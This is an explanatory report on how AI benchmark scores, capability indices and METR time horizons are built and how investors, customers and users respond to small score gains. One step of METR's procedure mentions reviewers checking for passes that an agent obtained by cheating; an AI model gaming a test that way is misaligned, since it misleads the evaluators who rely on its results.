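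Moonshot's Kimi K3 was different because it was not especially cheap. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with 57 points, level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the index's tests on K3 cost 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

Zhipu's 35% fall is the closest thing here to a large reaction to a modest score gap. GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model, about five points behind the best closed one. K3 was also behind the best closed models, so it probably led GLM-5.2 by less than five points. Taboga explains the fall as a reaction to a new competitor. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling models, while Tencent and Alibaba, whose shares hardly moved, develop models but also have other large businesses. Taboga's explanation seems more likely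 than a fixation on the index, though the two are hard to separate because the index is one way investors could tell K3 was a serious competitor.

These figures are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the releases. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Comparing Zhipu with Tencent gives a rough abnormal return of −34%. This comparison removes the effect of news that affected both companies equally, but not of news about Zhipu alone. Still, in both cases the news was that a competitor had come close to the leading closed models without taking first place, and in January 2025 that it had done so very cheaply.

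### What customers pay for

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter data on prices and usage with scores on the same index. Each extra point was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. But the score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and open models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score and similar features.

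The 3.9% figure comes from comparing models across the whole range of scores, and it doesn't mean that a developer whose model gains a point can charge 3.9% more. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the newer model did better on benchmarks. Demirer and colleagues also caution that a rise from 20 to 21 points may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61.

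Most usage goes to models that score well below the best one. In December 2025 the best model scored above 70, but about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 60 or less. Programmers used models with an average score of 51, while people who wanted translations used models averaging 32, so a one-point gain by the best model hardly matters to the people who wanted translations.

Borri and colleagues found that open models handled 48% of OpenRouter's tokens in April 2026 but earned only 15% of the money, so token counts overstate how much cheap models matter to developers' income. Customers who spend heavily choose expensive closed models, but not necessarily for their scores. Caoui cites a finding by Nagle and Yue that customers kept choosing closed models even when an open one was cheaper and performed better.

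Habit and convenience explain part of this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Customers were upgrading within a family they already used. In Microsoft's records of companies that rent models through Azure, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one.

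Upgrading to a newer model in the same family makes sense even for a small gain, because the price stays the same and switching takes little effort. Changing supplier takes more, because it can mean rewriting prompts, reconnecting tools and checking that everything still works. Some customers do it when the savings are large enough. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

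Some of the most successful releases did not have leading scores. xAI marketed Grok Code Fast 1 as a quick, cheap coding model, and it took a large share of usage from Google and Anthropic in the late summer of 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the most capable models either, but it seemed to bring in new usage without taking much from its rivals.

The data don't clearly show how sensitive customers are to price. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host of an open model cuts its price by 1%, its usage rises by about 1.1%. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with more detailed records and found no statistically significant effect. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, reports that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which would hide some of the effect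 of price.

A surge in usage during a new model's launch week is poor evidence that customers value a gain, because much of it comes from people trying the model once or twice. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that usage of new models rises quickly and levels off within weeks. In the records that Borri and colleagues studied, only about 5% of the accounts that tried a model were still using it in the twelfth week.

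Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Its customers probably include an unusually large share of software developers, and they can change models more easily than most companies can. If even they respond weakly to small differences in scores, large companies with long contracts probably respond less.

### What a point is worth to Arena's voters

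People voting on Arena compare free, anonymous answers, so price and habit don't affect their choices. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used 85,257 of these votes to estimate how much people value benchmark performance and various stylistic features.

In one of the main estimates, ten extra points on a benchmark index raise the appeal of a model's answers by 0.341 on the scale of a logit model, which converts differences in appeal into probabilities. One point is worth a tenth of that. If two models are otherwise identical and one scores a point higher, its chance of winning a vote that has a winner is about

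$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.034}} = 50.9\%$$

This corresponds to a lead of about 6 points on Arena's scale, roughly the standard error after 3,000 votes. A lead of ten benchmark points raises the chance of winning to 58%.

Style can outweigh a small benchmark gain. On the same scale, including a table adds 0.207, as much as six benchmark points, and tentative wording subtracts slightly more. An answer about 1,200 tokens longer than average gains as much as it would from 20 more benchmark points, but longer answers also tend to be more complete, so the effect is not purely a preference for length. Tables appeal to people looking for information but can put off people who want help with writing.

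Larger improvements do matter. Caoui estimates that the value users got from the available models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributes 61% of the gain to more capable models and the rest to style. For coding, the share from capability is 71%. People seem to respond to gains in capability roughly in proportion to their size, so they notice a year of accumulated gains even though they barely notice one point.

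### Interviews with buyers, and the claim about funding

The best direct evidence on how people use scores at work comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had used benchmarks or decided against them. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Academics mostly trusted public benchmarks to show progress in research. People in product and policy work often found them too different from their real tasks and ran their own tests.

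A small gain could still matter to such a buyer if it moves a model onto the shortlist. A company that tests only the three highest-scoring models won't try the fourth, even if it is a fraction of a point behind. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they covered few people, recruited partly through personal networks, and what people say about their decisions may differ from what they do.

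None of the 19 took part as an investor, and there seems to be no comparable study of the people who fund AI companies. There is therefore little evidence for the common claim that small benchmark gains drive funding. The claim is plausible, since companies advertise their rankings to investors, and Taboga remarks that "benchmarks are what markets observe". But investors may give scores little weight compared with revenue, and public share and bond prices provide almost no evidence of how a private funding round was negotiated.

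Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to tell whether investors and buyers respond to small gains in test scores. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, the company was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. The model's scores may have helped, but Moonshot also had recurring revenue of $300 million a year and so much demand for K3 that it temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers, and none of this depended on K3 beating a particular rival by a point.

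The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a developer has to stay close to the leaders for customers and investors to take it seriously. To test the stronger claim, that investors respond to small gains, researchers could compare developers that narrowly took first place on a well-known benchmark with those that narrowly missed it. Luck largely decides such close results, so if the winners then raised more money on better terms, investors would be giving small gains too much weight. The study would need the dates and terms of many private funding rounds, which companies often keep confidential.

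## Combined indices: putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3 came third, is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for a model's general ability. Such an index can help show how fast AI improves over several years, which a one-point lead can't. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to do this. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and most models from 2020 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for this year's models.

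### Equal points, unequal gains

Suppose one model's score rises from 50% to 55% and another's from 90% to 95%. Both gain five points, but the second model removes a larger share of its failures. Its gain is the greater achievement if the last tasks are the hardest, but may be trivial if the model only learned the answer format those tasks require. The percentages don't show which is the case.

The problem gets worse when people judge the speed of progress from a chart of scores. Take a benchmark with many tasks of medium difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard. If AI's ability rose by the same amount every year, the best score might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains would be 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Someone looking at the chart could conclude that progress sped up and then slowed down, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

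### Ability, difficulty and slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to remove this distortion. In June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, where two of the five researchers work, funded the research. The method is similar to item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams.

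The index gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. An S-shaped curve links them to the score that the model should get:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but only within a narrow range of ability.

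The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so ability is hard to estimate from scores near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted for guessing and similar effects, lie between 10% and 90%.

### An example with two models and three benchmarks

Suppose that an old model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, while a new model took the medium one and a hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, give all three benchmarks a slope of 0.1 and set the medium one's difficulty at 140. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark from the score, *s*:

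$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

1. The old model scored 27% on the medium benchmark, which puts it 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, at 130.
2. The new model scored 73% on the same benchmark, which puts it 10 points above, at 150.
3. The old model scored 90% on the easy benchmark, so it is 22 points above that benchmark, whose difficulty must be 108.
4. The new model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 160.

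The formula can now fill in the two tests that the models never took:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Old model (130) | New model (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 108 | 90% | 98.5% (predicted) |
| Medium | 140 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 160 | 5% (predicted) | 27% |

The same 20-point difference in ability produces a score gap of 8.5 percentage points on the easy benchmark, 46 on the medium one and 22 on the hard one.

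In this example, the medium benchmark is the only link between the models. If the old model's harness had crashed on some of its tasks, the error would have changed the estimates of the old model's ability, the easy benchmark's difficulty and the gap between the models. The real index has many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes fits so many scores exactly, so a computer searches for the values that fit best.

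The scale is also arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two points by convention, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero has no meaning, these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

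Epoch AI has since replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a 90% interval of plausible values, except the two models that define the scale. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and allows direct comparisons between models.

### How fast the index has risen

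Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Converted using the two fixed models, that is roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the current scale, so a lead of one ECI point equals about a month of progress or less. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four to five months of progress at that rate.

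Differences in ECI are easier to picture between models in the same family. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scored 8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and scored 19%.

The evidence that progress sped up is weaker than the evidence that it happened at all. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' abilities, the bend fell in April 2024, and the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units before it to 0.69 after. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just below their chosen threshold of two. When they tried the method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

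Epoch AI later compared four measures and concluded that several had clearly accelerated, apparently with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The choice of tests could also explain part of the speed-up, because the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

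### Artificial Analysis and its weighted average

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It runs the same tests on every model itself and takes a weighted average of the scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1. The last column below, calculated from the weights, shows how much the index rises if a model solves one more task on every attempt.

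| Test | Weight | Tasks | Index points for one more task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 | depends on comparisons with other models |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source programs) | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts and invented answers) | 15% | 3,000 | less than 0.01 for accuracy |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
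| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | 0.01 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |

One physics problem counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond, and solving four more physics problems raises the index by one point. AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, as in chess, instead of a percentage because AI judges compare models' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

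A score that combines nine tests still depends partly on luck in which tasks they contain, because the smallest tests carry so much weight. By a rough calculation, the index's standard error is up to 1.5 points for a model that solves about half the tasks in each test, even without counting AA-Briefcase. Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the error, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

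Federiakin (2025), a psychologist who studies testing, makes a different criticism of averages in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. Federiakin points out that a plain average treats all tasks as interchangeable, although success on a hard task should count for more and some tasks provide almost no information about ability. Item response theory estimates these differences from the data but requires extra assumptions. With a weighted average, the people who run the index decide how much each test counts.

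The average also has advantages, since anyone can recalculate it and every model is run on the same tests under the same conditions. Epoch AI, by contrast, fills gaps in its data with scores that developers reported. It acknowledges that developers may have picked flattering results, and tries to limit the bias with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

### The revisions of 2026

An average of fixed tests saturates when the tests do, so Artificial Analysis has to keep replacing the tests in its index. It has published nine versions of the index in 2026, four of them in September. Of the ten tests in January's version, six are gone and the other four remain only in newer editions. The October revision, version 5.0, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond and added tests of coding and science.

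The June revision shows how much the choice of tests can matter. A Chinese site's copy of the rankings, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), gives the scores on 31 May under version 4.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) published new scores under version 4.1 about two weeks later.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
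| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |

Opus 4.8 kept its one-point lead over GPT-5.5, but its lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from 7 points to 13. Artificial Analysis had removed an instruction-following test, replaced two agent tests, and given agent tasks more weight. Neither version is wrong, since a buyer who wants an agent may prefer the new mix. But a chart that joined the two versions would make all three models appear to get worse in June. On the ECI, a harder benchmark mostly gets a higher difficulty rating, and the models' ability scores stay roughly the same.

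No formula can supply good tests, however. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means improving a model step by step against a fixed score. Lambert thinks developers have a much clearer, though expensive, method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models. The ECI has the same difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are because so few models have done well on them.

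### METR's index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has its own statistical index, the MCI. It appears in a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The report covers METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research, a narrower subject than the ECI's. A model that improved only at interpreting photographs could rise on Epoch AI's index without becoming more useful to AI researchers, so the two indices can disagree without either being wrong.

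### Why a trend can be certain when its steps are not

Suppose that the top score on a 500-task benchmark rises from 50% to 80% in steps of 0.8 points, which takes about 38 new records. The standard error of the first score is 2.2 points and that of the last is 1.8. Even if the two models had faced different sets of tasks, the standard error of the whole rise would be

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

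A rise of 30 points is more than ten standard errors, so luck can't explain it. But each of the 38 records along the way added only 0.8 points, which is about half a standard error even when both models are tested on the same tasks. Nobody could say with confidence which of those records were real improvements.

The chance errors don't build up along the way, because an error in any intermediate model's score changes two steps by equal and opposite amounts. If the tenth model's score was two points too high, the step up to it looks two points too large and the next step two points too small. When we add up the steps, only the errors in the first and last models' scores remain.

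The rise has to exceed the likely effect of changes in test conditions as well as chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score reached 80.9% by February 2026, 47.7 points above the 33.2% that GPT-4o scored in August 2024. Subtracting 15 points for the largest harness effect that Epoch AI found, and another 6.2 for the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, leaves more than 26 points. Memorised answers could account for some of those too, but they would have to account for over 130 further tasks to erase the rise. The same deductions would be more than the six points gained in the last six months of that period.

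### Uneven abilities

A single number can hide large differences between a model's abilities. Raschka, who explains the Artificial Analysis index on his website, gives the example of Mistral Large 4. Its overall score of 26.0 is the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A company that relied on the overall score would expect too little of the model on office documents and too much on physics.

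The ECI has the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham, which found that two factors explain most of the variation in scores. One is general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

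Still, the general factor explains a lot. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81, so they accounted for 81% of the variation between models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average was 0.71. Some of this agreement was easy to get because, as in other comparisons, the models ranged from very small to very large. Even with an R² of 0.81, the typical error is 11 points if the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, so the index can't predict which of two similar models will do better on a particular test.

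Epoch AI also publishes narrower indices for users who care about one field, such as mathematics, software engineering or cybersecurity. A model might score 160 for mathematics but 155 overall. *BenchMIRT*, a method that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, analyses benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

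The choice of benchmarks affects a combined index even when every score is accurate. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their method, although the models' answers hadn't changed. An index with many coding tests will favour models that are good at coding. Adding more benchmarks helps only if they cover something new. Federiakin argues that no set of questions, however large, can be shown to represent the whole of something as broad as mathematical reasoning.

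Contamination causes a similar problem. If each of 41 benchmarks has an independent error of 2 points, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by only about 0.3 points. But if a model's training data included material that raised all 41 scores by 3 points, the average would also be 3 points too high. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index understates the lead of closed models.

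An error of this kind that stays constant over time can distort a comparison between two developers, but it doesn't create a trend. If contamination raised every model's scores by the same 3 points in every year, the 3 points would cancel when we subtracted old scores from new ones. To produce a false trend, the error would have to keep growing. That is possible, since developers train on more material every year, and it is a good reason to check an index against tests outside it.

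Ho and colleagues made one such check with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. They used about 60% of the models to fit the relationship between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. For 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but they shared far fewer models with METR's data. The index therefore contains information about longer software tasks that a typical benchmark lacks. The check isn't fully independent, because a developer that concentrates on coding will raise its models' scores on both measures.

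### No natural unit

The ECI gives more weight to a rise from 90% to 95% than to one from 50% to 55%, but how much more depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the rise from 50% to 55% is worth 2.0 index points and the rise from 90% to 95% is worth 7.5. Nobody has separately measured how much more ability the second rise requires, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but put different distances between the models.

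Epoch AI says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When the index launched, for example, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a year of steady progress on the index multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the same models form a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons.

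One way around this is to describe gains by comparison with familiar models. On the original scale, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1-mini was about halfway between them. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but it doesn't prove that the two halves were equal gains in ability. The order of models that are far apart is much more reliable, because stretching or squeezing the scale can't reverse it, although doing so can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one.

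Equal steps on a time-horizon scale are not equally hard for AI either, even though hours and minutes look like natural units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

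## Time horizons and scored forecasts: judging progress over years

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, and a point on a capability index means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time skilled people take to complete a task. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since published horizons for many leading models.

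### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
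2. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for passes that the agent got by cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of a difficulty rating:

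$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with these results:

| Time a person needs | Share of attempts that pass | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 11% |

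The best-fitting curve has a β of about 1 and crosses 50% at two hours, although the set contains no two-hour tasks. METR also reports the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, which is 30 minutes here.

If a newer model with the same β passes 55% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is 2 × 0.55/0.45, or about 2 hours 27 minutes. A gain of five percentage points in the middle of the curve therefore lengthens the horizon by 22%, which sounds more impressive.

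A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the AI can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI may be much more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

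### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR said that if this continued, in under five years AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

Progress since then has been faster. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 for the earlier seven-month doubling. If the earlier trend had continued, the best horizon would now be about seven hours. The comparison is rough because the earlier one-hour horizon was measured on different tasks, but a fourfold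 difference is hard to explain by the change of tasks alone.

The exact pace is less certain. In January, METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while one version of GPT-4 lost 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend became steeper:

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
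|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | not given |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | not given |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | – |

A doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by 7 in a year, and one every 89 days multiplies it by 17. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the choice of tasks and starting date affects the estimated doubling time a good deal, though every estimate for recent years is shorter than seven months.

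### How small a difference the method can detect

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the larger set of tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. On the same tasks, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes, with an interval from just under two hours to eight hours.

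Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.5 times GPT-5's, which is not enough to show that Opus 4.5 was the better model. With intervals this wide, the ratio would have to be about 2.8 to show that if the two errors were independent. The errors of models tested on the same tasks typically have a correlation of one half, which lowers the required ratio to about 2, or 3.6 months of progress at the current pace.

One of the method's main developers gives similar advice in a January note on its limitations, writing that it "makes little sense" to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best (METR, 2026). The long-run slope was always more important.

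Many errors that make a single horizon wrong don't affect the slope of the trend. If METR's testers were slow and every task really took half as long as measured, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. To distort the trend, an error has to be proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones.

### Why measurement is getting harder

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few left. Only 31 tasks in the January set were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. New tasks are expensive because a professional needs more than three working days for one attempt at a 27-hour task, and the attempt may fail.

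When long tasks are scarce, other parts of the data determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. In a March analysis of modelling choices (METR, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, although it occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though this was strictly better performance. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose as expected, almost doubling to more than two hours.

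A few tasks can matter as much. Removing the tasks whose text is public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few of the removed research-engineering tasks. Contamination is a possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar tasks elsewhere. The analyst suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few tasks there are.

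METR had also found a mistake in its curve fitting that month, and correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. Most of these changes stay inside the published intervals, but the intervals are wide, so this is weak evidence that the method is precise.

The November update added tasks that a program cannot score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

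AI has improved somewhat on these tasks. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two ratings on a short verbal scale, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will stay hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure covers the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest.

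### Objections to the tasks and the human times

METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two. The January note acknowledges that this could bias the selection towards tasks on which AI is about to improve. Developers also train models on this kind of task, where a program can check the answer. METR therefore has trouble writing gradable tasks that don't overstate how well models do in ordinary work.

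Time horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR replies that the other fields it studied show similar exponential growth from different starting points. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't justify reading "27 hours" as a horizon for work in general.

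*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR has too few long tasks, and objects to drawing large conclusions about the future of AI from "just 14 samples". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it notes, passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a horizon well above an hour. METR's estimate was 59 minutes because the model passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the whole curve down. The objection is fair for any single model's estimate. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in January, and the November tasks extend the range again.

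The human times are noisy too. METR's March analysis estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks at the top of the range probably look longer than they are, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the analyst could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

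METR also ignores failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted these failures and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as one would expect if most of the errors affect all models alike.

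ErnestScribbler could not test one remaining possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating recent horizons and the pace of progress. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related worry that, because METR had to estimate the lengths of most long tasks, a consistent error in those estimates could exaggerate or hide the acceleration of 2025.

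### Cleaner conditions than real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and the people it times are new to the project, which METR compares to being a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows a program well might fix in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace two hours of that employee's work. METR also found that models scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

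Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam derives from models' capability-index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI has said that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on the tasks in METR's original set.

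If the time horizon on real work always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would reach the benchmark's current level in about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A widening gap would give METR's critics a stronger objection than a constant one, but the evidence for it covers only four months at one company. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from another index, not horizons that METR measured.

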